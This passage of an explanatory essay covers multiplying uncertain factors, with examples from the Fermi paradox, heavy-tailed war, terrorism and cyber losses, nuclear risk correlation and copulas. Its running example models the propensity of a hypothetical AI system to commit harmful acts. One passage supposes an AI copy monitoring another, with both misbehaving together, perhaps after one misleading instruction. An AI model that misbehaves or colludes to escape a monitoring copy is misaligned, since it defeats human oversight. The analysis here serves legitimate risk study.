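When evidence changes the estimate of N, each factor's share of the change is proportional to the square of its width, so the widest factor changes most. Sandberg puts the uncertainty about the emergence of life and intelligence at 100 orders of magnitude or more, and the uncertainty about a civilisation's lifespan at about 7. If those figures are the widths of two lognormal factors, their squares are 10,000 and 49, so the first factor accounts for 99.5 percent of the change. Evidence that lowered the estimate of N by ten orders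 of magnitude would then lower the expected lifespan by only about 11 percent.

This result bears on the idea of a Great Filter, a step between dead matter and a visible civilisation that almost nothing gets past. Humanity has already passed the filter if it is the origin of life, but if it is the survival of technological civilisations, the failure to detect any others is a bad sign for our future. In the model, that failure mostly lowers the estimates of how often life and intelligence arise, so it gives little reason to expect an early end for humanity. Sandberg notes that the conclusion could reverse if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

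The recalculation also assumes that the factors are independent. Häggström and Verendel showed that updates about the Great Filter can behave unexpectedly when beliefs about the factors are strongly correlated. Sandberg replies that Drake divided the problem into naturally independent steps, and that the cases worked through in a supplement do not suggest that correlation would overturn the result.

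### Disputed inputs

James Fodor rebuilt the model with his own code and concluded that the paradox remains open. One of his objections is to the multiplication itself. Four of the seven factors are fractions, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so any new doubt about them widens the range mostly downward. He points out that if scientists thought of further chemical routes by which life might begin, they would become less certain about fl and the model's estimate would fall, even though extra routes can only make life more likely.

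Defenders of the paper replied that multiplying independent probabilities is not a bias, and that separate routes to life should be added inside fl before it is multiplied by the other factors. Both points are correct, but a single wide lognormal does not add the routes. One reader who otherwise thought Fodor was fundamentally wrong accepted that a model that included the extra routes would give more weight to life being common.

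Fodor also asks why fl alone gets such an elaborate model. He replaced it with a log-uniform range taken from published estimates, like the one used for fi, and the chance of being alone in the observable universe dropped from 26 percent in his version of the original to 0.004 percent. But the chance of being alone in the galaxy was still 50 percent. His objection therefore weakens the claim about the universe much more than the claim about the galaxy. He also found that the paper had misreported four of the six lowest published estimates that he could check. This affects only the first method, because the authors' own ranges do not use those estimates.

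His preferred inputs allow up to 100 habitable planets and moons per star and put fl between 0.01 and 1. They give a 6 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and almost no chance that we are alone in the universe. The range for fl relies on an argument by Lineweaver and Davis, who used how early life appeared on Earth to infer with 95 percent confidence that life starts on more than 13 percent of Earth-like planets.

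*The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) disputes that conclusion because Lineweaver and Davis began with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. That distribution gives a 95 percent chance that the fraction is above 5 percent before anyone considers the fossils, even though it looks neutral. The fossil evidence then raises the 95 percent lower bound only from 5 to 13 percent. Anyone who starts by giving serious weight to a fraction of one in a trillion will end up much less confident.

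Lumina shared some of Fodor's unease, called the range for λVt implausibly large, and tried milder versions. The chance that N is below 1 is 17 percent with fl fixed at 16 percent, and 23 percent with a distribution for fl that has a mean of 9 percent. Across all these models the chance runs from 6 to 84 percent, depending on the inputs, so the paper's exact figure of 52 percent deserves little trust. But even 6 percent is far higher than the toy model's 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and high enough that the observation is not much of a paradox.

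### Later work on the shape of the distribution

A factor that is almost always near 0 or near 1 can look like an artefact of the lognormal. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reached a similar shape by another route. They treat the galaxy as a fixed number of places that a civilisation could occupy. Civilisations arise in empty places at one rate and die out in occupied places at another. When births balance deaths, the occupied fraction is

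F = r / (1 + r)

where r is the birth rate divided by the death rate. Nobody knows r to within many orders of magnitude, so they give it a log-uniform distribution. F is then near 0 for most small values of r and near 1 for most large ones. If r could lie anywhere from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, for example, F would be between 1 and 99 percent in only four of the 20 orders of magnitude.

Kipping and Lewis argue that a full galaxy conflicts with what astronomers observe and with Earth's own history, most of which passed without even multicellular life. A search can therefore be expected to succeed only if r lies in the narrow band between the two extremes. This supports the two-peaked shape that Fodor and Lumina criticised, but it does not establish how wide the range should be or how much probability belongs at each end.

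*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) was an earlier attempt to derive a distribution from very general assumptions. It gives an 18 percent chance that aliens exist anywhere in the observable universe, with a range of 1.4 to 47 percent under other assumptions. The author leans towards thinking we are isolated but warns against confidence, a conclusion close to that of Sandberg and colleagues.

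Other civilisations could exist without our having heard from them. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models contact directly. In the model, each habitable planet moves at random, forwards or backwards, through four stages, from no life to a civilisation that sends and receives signals. Contact requires that signals from a planet within detection range reach Earth during the roughly 65 years in which anyone here could have received them. The median probability of contact is below 0.42 across a wide range of parameter choices, and below 0.06 if planets typically need 4.5 billion years to reach the last stage, as Earth did.

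Howard argued that the probability of a single event is the mean over the analyst's distribution, so the probability of contact could be well above these medians. The medians do show that contact is unlikely under many reasonable choices, including some with many civilisations.

### What was dissolved

Several readers accepted the arithmetic but objected to the word "dissolving". A commenter on Lumina's article compared the method to giving a 50 percent chance to the astronomers who expect many civilisations and 50 percent to those who expect almost none, then concluding that there is a 50 percent chance we are alone. On this view, the optimists believe they have reasons for their high values, which the paper never addresses. Another critic complained that Fermi's question is still open, because we live in one universe with one set of values and want to know which factor is small and why.

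Both complaints are fair, but they concern a different question. The paradox was that the silence seemed almost impossible given what we know, and that requires a confident lower limit on every factor. If any one factor might well be tiny, the silence is unsurprising. An optimist can still restore the paradox with good evidence that fl is high. Until then, there is less need for theories in which aliens hide from us or always destroy themselves, though the calculation doesn't rule them out.

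There is also a dispute about whether our own existence is evidence that civilisations are common. Some critics argue that we should give extra weight to universes with many civilisations like ours, because more observers would find themselves in our position there. That would raise every factor and could bring back much of the paradox. Kipping and Lewis argue instead that our existence is no evidence either way, since nobody could have observed its absence. Ordinary threat estimates don't have this problem, because an analyst can count the incidents whether there are none or 50. The exception is a threat that could kill everyone who might make the estimate.

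### Incidents instead of civilisations

The same mathematics applies to the toy galaxy and the hypothetical company's AI system. The company's 10 million runs correspond to the stars, and capability and propensity correspond to the nine factors. In both cases, using distributions greatly raises the chance that the count is zero but leaves the expected count unchanged. If the company only wants to know the average cost of incidents, and each costs about the same, it can just multiply the means.

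Fodor's complaint about fractions also applies here. If an analyst splits an attack into more and more stages, and gives each an independent range from 1 down to some very small number, the estimated chance of success keeps shrinking. This is justified only if each stage is a real obstacle and the doubts about the stages are separate. Sandberg suggests using the method for risks such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, and Lumina has been exploring it for risks from AI. For the laboratory case, Sandberg stresses the high end of the distribution, where a risk that looks acceptable at its likely value can have a heavy tail of much worse values.

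Unlike astronomers, threat analysts can often collect more data. Suppose the company completes its 10 million runs without an incident. Bayes' rule lowers the midpoint of the propensity estimate, measured on a logarithmic axis, from 1 in a million to about 1 in 9 million, but lowers the midpoint for capability only from 0.1 to about 0.065. Propensity covers four orders of magnitude and capability two, so their variances are in a ratio of 4 to 1. The rule for lognormals would therefore assign 80 percent of the combined fall to propensity, close to the actual share of about 84 percent.

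The expected number of incidents in the next 10 million runs drops from 23.3 to 0.24, because most of the old mean came from cases that the quiet period has made very unlikely. The chance of at least one incident drops less, from 56 to 17 percent. The two factors also stop being independent. If later tests showed that the system nearly always succeeds when it attempts the act, the analyst would have to lower the estimated attempt rate below the estimate based on the quiet period alone.

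## Heavy tails and the widest factor

A heavy tail in a threat product can run toward zero or upward. Capability and propensity cannot exceed 1, but either could be one in a million or one in a trillion, so their long tail runs toward zero and is visible only on a logarithmic axis. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, uncertainty about the origin of life produces such a tail, with a 38 percent chance that N is below 1 in 10 billion. Numbers of attackers, attempts and losses have no nearby upper limit, so their long tail runs upward.

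A tail toward zero has almost no effect on the mean. In the running example, half of the probability for propensity lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million, yet this half contributes only 1 percent of the 23.3 expected incidents. If propensity were exactly zero in those cases, the expected number would still be 23.1. This tail mainly affects the median and the chance of no incidents. An upper tail, by contrast, can account for most of the mean.

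### Shares of the log-variance

When factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms (log-variances) add up, so each factor's share of the total measures how much it contributes to the spread over orders of magnitude. A log-uniform factor that covers w orders of magnitude has a log-variance of w²/12, so propensity accounts for 80 percent of the total and capability for 20 percent.

| | Propensity | Capability | Total log-variance | Change |
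|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | |
| Propensity range halved to two orders of magnitude | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −60% |
| Capability range halved to one order of magnitude | 1.33 | 0.08 | 1.42 | −15% |

Even learning the exact capability would cut the total by only 20 percent, a third of what halving the range for propensity achieves.

This suggests spending research effort on the factor with the widest uncertainty. Suppose the company can pay for a study that shows whether propensity is above or below 1 in a million, or for one that shows whether capability is above or below 0.1. The expected number of incidents would be either 46 or 0.46 after the propensity study, and either 42 or 4.2 after the capability study. Both pairs average 23.3, because nobody knows in advance which way a study will move the estimate. But the two possible results differ by a factor of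 100 for the propensity study and only 10 for the capability study.

The amount of testing required could reverse the choice of which factor to measure. Estimating a propensity near 1 in a million takes millions of runs, while testers can measure capability by instructing the system to make the attempt.

Log-variance is also a poor guide for anyone who cares mainly about expected harm, because it weights both ends of a range equally. Ruling out either the lowest or the highest order of magnitude for propensity cuts the total log-variance by 35 percent. But ruling out the lowest would raise the expected number of incidents from 23.3 to 31, while ruling out the highest would lower it to 3.1.

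### How a power law passes its tail to the product

Upper tails need a different measure. A quantity X has a power-law tail if, for large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1.2, values ten times as large are about 16 times as rare. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. A lognormal can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude, but it always falls faster in the end.

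Breiman's lemma describes what happens when a power-law factor X is multiplied by an independent positive factor Y with a lighter tail. The product keeps the exponent of X, and Y only rescales the tail:

P(X × Y > x) ≈ E[Y^α] × P(X > x)

*A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (Cui and Wang, 2024) credits Breiman with the version of the theorem for exponents up to 1 and Cline and Samorodnitsky with the complete one. The usual condition is that E[Y^(α+ε)] is finite for some small ε > 0. *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026) notes that a finite E[Y^α] is sufficient if X follows the power-law formula closely enough.

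If Y equals y, the product exceeds x whenever X exceeds x/y. This has probability C × (x/y)^(−α), which equals y^α times P(X > x). Averaging over the possible values of Y replaces y^α with E[Y^α].

Suppose that losses from one kind of attack start at $1 million and follow a power law with an exponent of 1.2. An analyst wants to apply this record to a new kind of target, where losses could equally well be ten times as large or a tenth as large. Y is then 10 or 0.1, and

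E[Y^1.2] = (10^1.2 + 0.1^1.2) / 2 = (15.85 + 0.06) / 2 ≈ 8.0

In the original record, an attack has a 0.025 percent chance of costing more than $1 billion. For the new target the chance is eight times as high, or 0.20 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which Y is 10. Plugging in the mean of Y, 5.05, gives a multiplier of 5.05^1.2, or 7.0, which is slightly too low. An analyst who used the geometric mean of 10 and 0.1, which is 1, would conclude that the new target was no more exposed than the old one.

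By Jensen's inequality, replacing Y with its mean understates the tail when α is above 1 and overstates it when α is below 1. For example, when α is 0.5, the correct scale is 1.7, but using the mean gives 2.2.

Capability and propensity are at most 1, so E[Y^α] is also at most 1 when Y is either of them. Multiplying by either one can lower a power-law tail but cannot change its exponent. If two factors both have power-law tails with different exponents, the product's tail has the smaller exponent.

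The factor that controls the extremes may therefore account for only a small share of the log-variance. Suppose the company knows only that its system will run at least 10 million times, and its estimate of the number of runs follows a power law with an exponent of 1.2. The number of runs then accounts for 7 percent of the log-variance, less than propensity or capability. But the mean number of runs is 60 million, which raises the expected number of incidents from 23.3 to 140. The average number of incidents has a 1.6 percent chance of exceeding 1,000, which is the highest it could be with exactly 10 million runs.

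### Infinite means

In a power-law tail with exponent α, each order of magnitude contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the one before, because its values are ten times as large and 10^α times as rare. With an exponent of 1.2, each contributes 63 percent as much as the one before, so the sum converges. With an exponent of 1, all contribute equally, so the sum grows without limit and the mean is infinite. With an exponent of 0.7, the contributions double each time.

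Any real quantity has some upper limit, which makes its mean finite. But if the exponent is 1 or less, the mean depends heavily on where the analyst puts that limit. These are the means for power laws that start at 1:

| Largest possible value | Mean with α = 1.2 | Mean with α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 145 |
| 1 billion | 5.9 | 1,167 |
| No limit | 6 | Infinite |

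The median with an exponent of 0.7 is about 2.7 in every row.

An analyst may not notice this in a Monte Carlo simulation, because the average of the draws is always finite. With an exponent of 0.7 and no upper limit, that average never settles, because sooner or later a new draw outweighs most of the earlier ones combined. A typical average from a million draws is about 19 times as high as one from a thousand. With an exponent of 1.2, the average does settle, but slowly. Halving its typical error takes 64 times as many draws, compared with four times as many for a quantity with a finite variance.

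Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, stress that a finite average in the data cannot rule out an infinite-mean model. They accept that analysts can impose a limit or use a lighter tail, but warn that such corrections "may give varying or even misleading results".

Ordinary inputs can also produce infinite means. Chen and Wang point out that if U is uniform between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. An attacker whose capability is U needs 1/U attempts on average to succeed. An analyst who assigns a uniform distribution to capability will therefore calculate an infinite expected number of attempts, although the median of 1/U is 2.

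### Estimates from wars, terrorism and cyber losses

Wars supply some of the longest records. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and fitted a power law to the 51 largest, which had at least 7,061 battle deaths each. The tail exponent, which is 1 less than the probability density exponent that researchers often report, was 0.53 ± 0.07. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) found values between 0.54 and 0.64 in three databases that also include other kinds of conflict.

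These estimates are all well below 1, but small differences between them change the predicted share of very deadly wars. With Clauset's exponent, 1.6 percent of wars above his threshold would be at least as deadly as the Second World War. Moving the exponent to either end of his margin of error changes that share to 0.9 or 2.8 percent.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) estimated a tail exponent of about 0.67 from 565 conflicts over the last two thousand years. An exponent that low implies an infinite mean, but a war's death toll cannot exceed the world population. They therefore rescaled the casualty figures so that this limit, 7.2 billion, moved to infinity while smaller values hardly changed. They then fitted a power-law tail to the rescaled figures and converted it back to obtain a finite mean.

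For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties, rescaled to today's population, this method gives a mean of 36.9 million casualties. The plain average of the recorded conflicts is only 17.7 million because the record contains nothing close to the limit. Raising the limit to 9 billion raises the mean to 40.4 million. The exact limit matters little here because everyone agrees on its order of magnitude. There is rarely such agreement about the limit on losses from a new technology.

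Researchers disagree more about whether one tail fits the whole record. Assuming that the process behind wars has not changed, Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance per century of another war as deadly as the Second World War. He finds that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another hundred years to be distinguishable from luck. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds two main breaks in the history of combat deaths, though its method assumes from the start that breaks are likely at the world wars. If the process did change, a single exponent fitted to two centuries of data may not describe the present.

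The tail may also fall off faster at the largest sizes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) models each year's battle deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor. In civil wars since 1946, a tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as likely as an equally large decrease. Wars between states can keep escalating, but civil wars tend to subside once they become very large, which limits their total size. A power law fitted to moderate civil wars would therefore exaggerate the largest ones.

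For terrorism, the dispute is about the shape of the curve. Clauset and Woodard, in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), estimated the probability that the years 1968 to 2007 would include at least one attack as deadly as those of September 11, 2001. A lognormal tail gives 11 percent and a stretched exponential gives 19 percent. Both tails eventually fall faster than any power law, and the power-law models give higher probabilities. Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 range from 4 to 94 percent, depending on the model and the frequency of attacks. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) stresses that this frequency can change greatly within a few years, so the tail explains only part of that range.

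Data on large cyber losses are sparser. Chen and Wang cite studies that put the tail exponent between 0.6 and 0.7. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) identified more than 150 multi-victim events in insurance claims. They estimate an exponent of 0.74, using the number of victims as a proxy for economic loss. A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff both fit slightly better than a pure power law, but the data are not sufficient to distinguish among the three.

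Henderson and colleagues extrapolate to an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data. Across 10,000 resampled versions of the claims, the return period, or expected time between such events, averages 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. That average probably understates the risk because, by Jensen's inequality, the mean of the return periods is at least as long as the return period implied by the mean yearly rate. The expected frequency is therefore at least one event in 206 years and may be considerably higher.

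*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) considers trimming extreme values from the loss data because it is doubtful that all of them turned into real losses. Trimming changes the estimated exponent, and uncertainty about the exponent can lead insurers to charge the wrong premium.

### Does the choice of tail decide the answer?

A skeptic can object that the result then comes from the analyst's choice of tail and depends little on the data. The objection is strongest for the mean of a quantity with a heavy upper tail, because that mean depends most on the largest values, which nobody has observed. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) finds that infinite-mean models fit several sets of losses better than finite-mean ones, but notes that one "can never say for sure" that such a model generated the data.

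*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* replies that point estimates "implicitly claim complete certainty about all the parameters". A point estimate amounts to a distribution with no width, which is a stronger assumption than almost any plausible tail.

Saying that a best guess is only meant as a typical value is a fair defense of using a median, but it does not help anyone who needs a mean. The mean of a power law with an exponent of 0.7 depends on the largest possible value, so the analyst must first decide whether that value is a thousand or a billion. An analyst who uses the average of past losses makes this decision implicitly, by giving no weight to any loss larger than the worst so far. In the war data, that would cut the estimated mean by half.

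However, the reply does not show that any particular tail is right, and averaging over several candidates does not solve the problem. If one candidate has an exponent of 1 or less and no upper limit, the combined mean is infinite even if that candidate has only a 1 percent chance of being correct. The analyst has to justify an upper limit from outside the data, as Cirillo and Taleb did with the world's population, and show how the mean changes with that limit.

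Other results depend less on the choice of tail. An attack on the scale of September 11 was not a freak event under any of Clauset and Woodard's models. The models' estimates of its probability differ, but the ranges overlap, and none gives much weight to a probability below 1 percent.

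## Correlated factors

When two factors are correlated, the mean of their product is the product of their means plus their covariance:

E(x × y) = E(x) × E(y) + Cov(x, y)

The covariance of two factors x and y is the average of (x − E(x)) × (y − E(y)). Suppose a group makes either 1 or 9 attacks a year and each attack injures either 1 or 9 people, with both values equally likely for each factor. Both means are 5, so if the factors are independent, the expected number of injuries is 25 a year. If the high values always occur together, the covariance is 16 and the product is either 1 or 81, with a mean of 41. If a high value of one always comes with a low value of the other, the covariance is −16 and the product is always 9.

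For jointly lognormal factors, the correction is a multiplier:

E(x × y) = E(x) × E(y) × exp(ρσ₁σ₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the factors' logarithms (from −1 to 1), and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of those logarithms. The logarithm of the product has a variance of σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂. The mean of a lognormal is its median times exp(half the variance of its logarithm), so correlation multiplies the product's mean by exp(ρσ₁σ₂). Correlation does not change the product's median.

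The table shows the multiplier for two factors that are equally uncertain.

| 90% range of each factor, either side of its median | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 100 times | 7.1 | 50 | 2,500 |

A weak correlation between two factors barely changes the mean of their product if their distributions are narrow, but it can raise the mean sevenfold if they are very wide. The largest multipliers apply only to quantities with no nearby upper limit, so they don't apply to probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

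### Events, quantities and estimates

Some dependence is between events, since an attack cannot succeed unless somebody attempts it. Making capability conditional on an attempt already deals with this.

Intent and capability can also be correlated in the world, because an actor that wants to attack will usually work on acquiring the means. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a group is committed to violence. A committed group has a 40 percent chance of attempting an attack this year and a 50 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. For an uncommitted group, the figures are 2 percent and 5 percent. Mean intent is then 5.8 percent and mean capability is 9.5 percent, which multiply to 0.55 percent. The correct probability of a successful attack is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2.09 percent, almost four times as high.

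Both capability figures in this example were already conditional on an attempt. The mistake was to average them without considering that an attempt would raise the probability that the group is committed from 10 to 69 percent. With that change, the probability of success given an attempt is 36 percent, and multiplying it by the 5.8 percent probability of an attempt gives the right answer. The National Research Council accepted this kind of conditional estimate in principle.

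The dependence can also be negative, for instance if the states with the most destructive weapons have the most to lose by using them. Experiments are needed to determine whether capability and propensity rise together in AI systems.

Estimates of two quantities can be correlated even when the quantities themselves are unrelated, which is called state-of-knowledge correlation. If an analyst learns about both a group's plans and its weapons from one informant who exaggerates, both estimates will be too high. If a company measures a system's propensity and capability in the same test environment, and the system behaves differently in real use, both measurements may be wrong in the same direction.

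Evidence about the product of the two factors can also make them correlated, as it did after the hypothetical company's 10 million runs without an incident. The mean propensity is then 5.3 in 10 million and the mean capability is 0.145. Multiplying these means by another 10 million runs gives 0.77 expected incidents, about three times the correct figure of 0.24, because the two factors are now negatively correlated.

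### The running example with dependence

In the original example, propensity and capability were independent. At one extreme, they could instead rise together perfectly, so that both are always at the same percentile of their distributions. The average number of incidents over 10 million runs is then log-uniform from 0.001 to 1,000, and its mean is (1,000 − 0.001)/ln(1,000,000), or 72.4.

At the other extreme, the highest propensity comes with the lowest capability, and the lowest propensity with the highest capability. The average then runs only from 0.1 to 10, and its mean is 9.9/ln(100), or 2.1. As long as the distributions of the individual factors stay the same, no form of dependence can push the mean outside the range between the means at these two extremes.

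| | Exactly opposed | Independent | Rising together perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of incidents | 2.1 | 23.3 | 72.4 |
| Median of the average number of incidents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident | 60% | 56% | 54% |
| Chance that the average exceeds 100 | 0% | 6% | 17% |

The expected number of incidents varies by a factor of 34, while the chance of at least one varies by only six percentage points and moves in the opposite direction. Positive correlation widens the distribution on a logarithmic axis without moving its center. It makes both very high and very low averages more likely, but the low ones hardly affect the mean, so the mean rises a great deal.

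The low and high ends of the distribution affect the chance of at least one incident about equally. If the average were known to be exactly 1, that chance would be 63 percent. As the distribution spreads out around 1, more of the probability goes to averages so low that an incident is very unlikely, or so high that one is nearly certain. In the limit, half the probability would be at each end and the chance would be 50 percent. The figures of 60, 56 and 54 percent approach that limit as the spread grows.

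With fewer runs, positive correlation raises the chance of at least one incident. If the company runs the system only 100,000 times, the median expected number of incidents is 0.01, so an incident is likely only if the expected number is far above the median. The chance of at least one incident is 2 percent if the factors are exactly opposed, 11.5 percent if they are independent, and 21 percent if they rise together. Whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk therefore depends on the question and the number of runs.

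### One unknown rate used twice

Nuclear engineers have dealt with correlated estimates for decades. Apostolakis and Kaplan described the problem in *Pitfalls in risk calculations* (1981). A power plant may have two valves in parallel, so the system fails only if both fail to open. If each valve's failure probability X is known, the valves fail independently, and the system fails with probability X². But nobody knows X exactly, and the analyst estimates it for both valves from the same records, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is also too low for the other.

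By the definition of variance, the mean of X² is

E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

An analyst who draws a separate value for each valve gets only the first term, the square of the mean. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives an example using figures from Apostolakis and Kaplan. The mean failure probability of a valve is 1.5 in 1,000, and the mean of its square is 6 in a million. Treating the estimates as independent gives 2.3 in a million for the system, which is too low by a factor of 2.7. It also makes the variance of the system's failure probability too small by a factor of about 51.

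For a lognormal X, the ratio of E(X²) to E(X)² is exp(σ²). A 90 percent range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median gives a σ of 1.40 and a ratio of 7.1, the same as the multiplier for two factors with ρ = 1. Three identical valves form three correlated pairs, so the ratio of E(X³) to E(X)³ is exp(3σ²), or about 360, if X is small enough that its upper limit of 1 doesn't matter. Redundant equipment therefore provides much less safety than multiplying best guesses implies.

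The same applies to copies of an AI system. Suppose the company uses one copy to watch another, and a harmful act escapes notice only if both misbehave. Both copies have the propensity from the running example. Squaring the mean propensity gives a 1.2 in 10 billion chance that both misbehave. The mean of the square is 5.4 in 10 billion, which is 4.6 times as high. The second figure is correct only if the copies act independently once the propensity is known. The chance would be higher still if one misleading instruction could make both misbehave.

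Engineers call that last possibility common cause failure and treat it separately. A flood that disables two pumps connects them physically, while shared failure data connects the estimates of their failure rates. The NRC warns that accounting for one does not account for the other. The number of pumps involved can also differ, since a common cause might affect only the pumps in one system, while the same data might supply the failure rate for every pump of that type in the plant.

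### How nuclear regulators handle it

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst can easily account for the correlation by grouping all the components whose failure rates come from the same data. In each round, the computer draws one value for the group and uses it for every component. Two sets of valves with separate data form two groups, and the computer draws their values independently.

An American engineering standard sets three levels of detail for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), the models that engineers use to estimate the frequency of reactor accidents. At the highest level, analysts must always include state-of-knowledge correlation, and at the middle level they must include it when it is significant. At the lowest, a point estimate is enough if the correlation is unimportant. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, current version 2017)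 notes that finding out whether the correlation is important can take more work than including it.

A plant model may contain tens of thousands of combinations of failures that would damage the core, and analysts usually screen out the rarest, for example those with a frequency below 1 in a billion per year. If they calculate these frequencies from independent point estimates, they may discard combinations they should have kept, and those combinations will be missing from any later simulation, even one that uses the right correlations.

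The total effect may still be small. Choi (2018), in *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, examined a plant model with 24,083 combinations of failures, of which 3,641 contained correlated estimates. Including the correlation raised the mean frequency of core damage by only about 1 percent, from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years, presumably because the affected combinations contributed little to the total. Choi ran a simulation of 100,000 draws 100 times and found that its mean typically varied by 1.2 percent, so random error in a single simulation could hide this increase. He therefore calculated the mean with the lognormal formulas.

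A plant's accident frequency is a sum of thousands of terms, so a large error in a few of them may barely change the total. A threat estimate is more vulnerable to such errors because it may consist of a single product, with no other terms to dilute the error.

### From a judgment to a simulation

Most factors are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) describes a practical way to represent the cases in between. The analyst first specifies the distribution of each factor separately, then asks an expert how strongly the factors are correlated.

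The expert should give a rank correlation, which compares the percentiles of the two factors instead of their values. The ordinary correlation coefficient is misleading for long-tailed factors. In the running example, when propensity and capability are exactly opposed, the rank correlation is −1 but the ordinary correlation is only −0.41. The ordinary correlation can't go any lower than that, so an expert couldn't correctly give it as −0.8.

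Clemen and Reilly give three ways to get a correlation from an expert. An expert with statistical training can state it directly or choose among scatterplots. The third way is to ask the expert to imagine two cases drawn at random and give the probability that the one with the higher value of one factor also has the higher value of the other. This works for heights and weights, but it is awkward when there is only one case, such as a particular AI system.

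In the third method, the expert gives a conditional percentile. They state the percentile at which they would expect the system's capability to be if they learned that its propensity was at the 90th percentile of their own distribution. If they answer the 70th, the rank correlation is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.5.

Such judgments are rough. Clemen and Reilly tested the three methods on 58 business students, who judged how closely pairs of financial returns moved together. The average error was about 0.25 with every method. The students could tell strong correlations from weak ones but underestimated the strongest, giving averages of 0.77 to 0.81 for a pair whose actual correlation was 0.95. They had little experience in finance, so specialists might do better, but threat analysts rarely have 20 years of monthly data to check their judgments against.

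With three or more factors, the separate judgments about correlation can also contradict each other. If intent is strongly correlated with funding, and funding with capability, then intent and capability cannot be strongly negatively correlated. The analyst has to check the whole set of judgments and ask for them again if they are inconsistent.

A copula then joins the separate distributions together. Ruppert (2011), in *Statistics and Data Analysis for Financial Engineering*, defines it as the joint distribution of the factors after each has been converted to its percentile. It contains everything about how the factors depend on each other and nothing about their individual ranges. The analyst can therefore use one copula with any combination of lognormal, log-uniform or other distributions. Clemen and Reilly mainly use the normal copula, which borrows its pattern of dependence from correlated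 bell curves. For two factors, the simulation goes as follows:

1. Convert the rank correlation s into the correlation of the bell curves, r = 2 sin(πs/6). A rank correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.518.
2. Draw a value from each of two standard bell curves that have this correlation.
3. Convert each draw to a percentile. A draw of 1, for example, is at the 84th percentile.
4. Find the value of each factor at its percentile. The 84th percentile of propensity in the running example is 2.3 in 100,000.
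5. Multiply the factors, record the result, and repeat.

With a rank correlation of 0.5, the expected number of incidents in the running example is about 45, compared with 23.3 for independent factors.

### The same correlation with a different tail

Different copulas can have the same rank correlation but give different results at the extremes. Two simple copulas with a rank correlation of 0.5 illustrate this, and both can be checked by hand.

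Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that propensity and capability are always at the same percentile, perhaps because one hidden trait drives both, and a 50 percent chance that they are unrelated. We can call this the hidden-trait copula. The expected number of incidents is 72.4 in the first case and 23.3 in the second, so the overall expected number is their average, 47.9.

Suppose the analyst knows only that there is a 5 in 6 chance that both factors are above their medians or both are below, and that within each half they are independent. We call this the same-half copula. Both factors are above their medians with probability 5/12, and in that case the expected number of incidents is 84. Weighting all four combinations by their probabilities gives an overall mean of 35.8.

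| Dependence | Rank correlation | Expected number of incidents | Chance that the average exceeds 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 23 | 0.6% |
| Same-half copula | 0.5 | 36 | 0.9% |
| Normal copula | 0.5 | 45 | 2.2% |
| Hidden-trait copula | 0.5 | 48 | 2.8% |

An average above 500 is three times as likely under the hidden-trait copula as under the same-half copula. The gap widens at more extreme values. If propensity is in its top 1 percent, the chance that capability is too is just over 50 percent under the hidden-trait copula, but only 1.7 percent under the same-half copula. Under the normal copula, this chance falls toward zero as the cutoff becomes more extreme, though more slowly than under the same-half copula.

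An expert who gives a correlation of 0.5 may have any of these patterns in mind. The analyst can ask directly about the extremes, for example how likely a system with an exceptionally high propensity is to be exceptionally capable as well. If the expert cannot answer, the analyst can run the simulation with several copulas, or calculate bounds that hold for every form of dependence.

### When the correlation can be left out

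Several studies have asked when analysts can safely ignore correlation, including Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), which looked at its effect on estimates of health risk. According to Clemen and Reilly's summary, analysts can safely leave out a correlation if it is weak, if the factors are fairly certain, or if the factors have little influence on the result. Threat products often fail the last two conditions, because each factor can span several orders of magnitude and multiplies the whole result.

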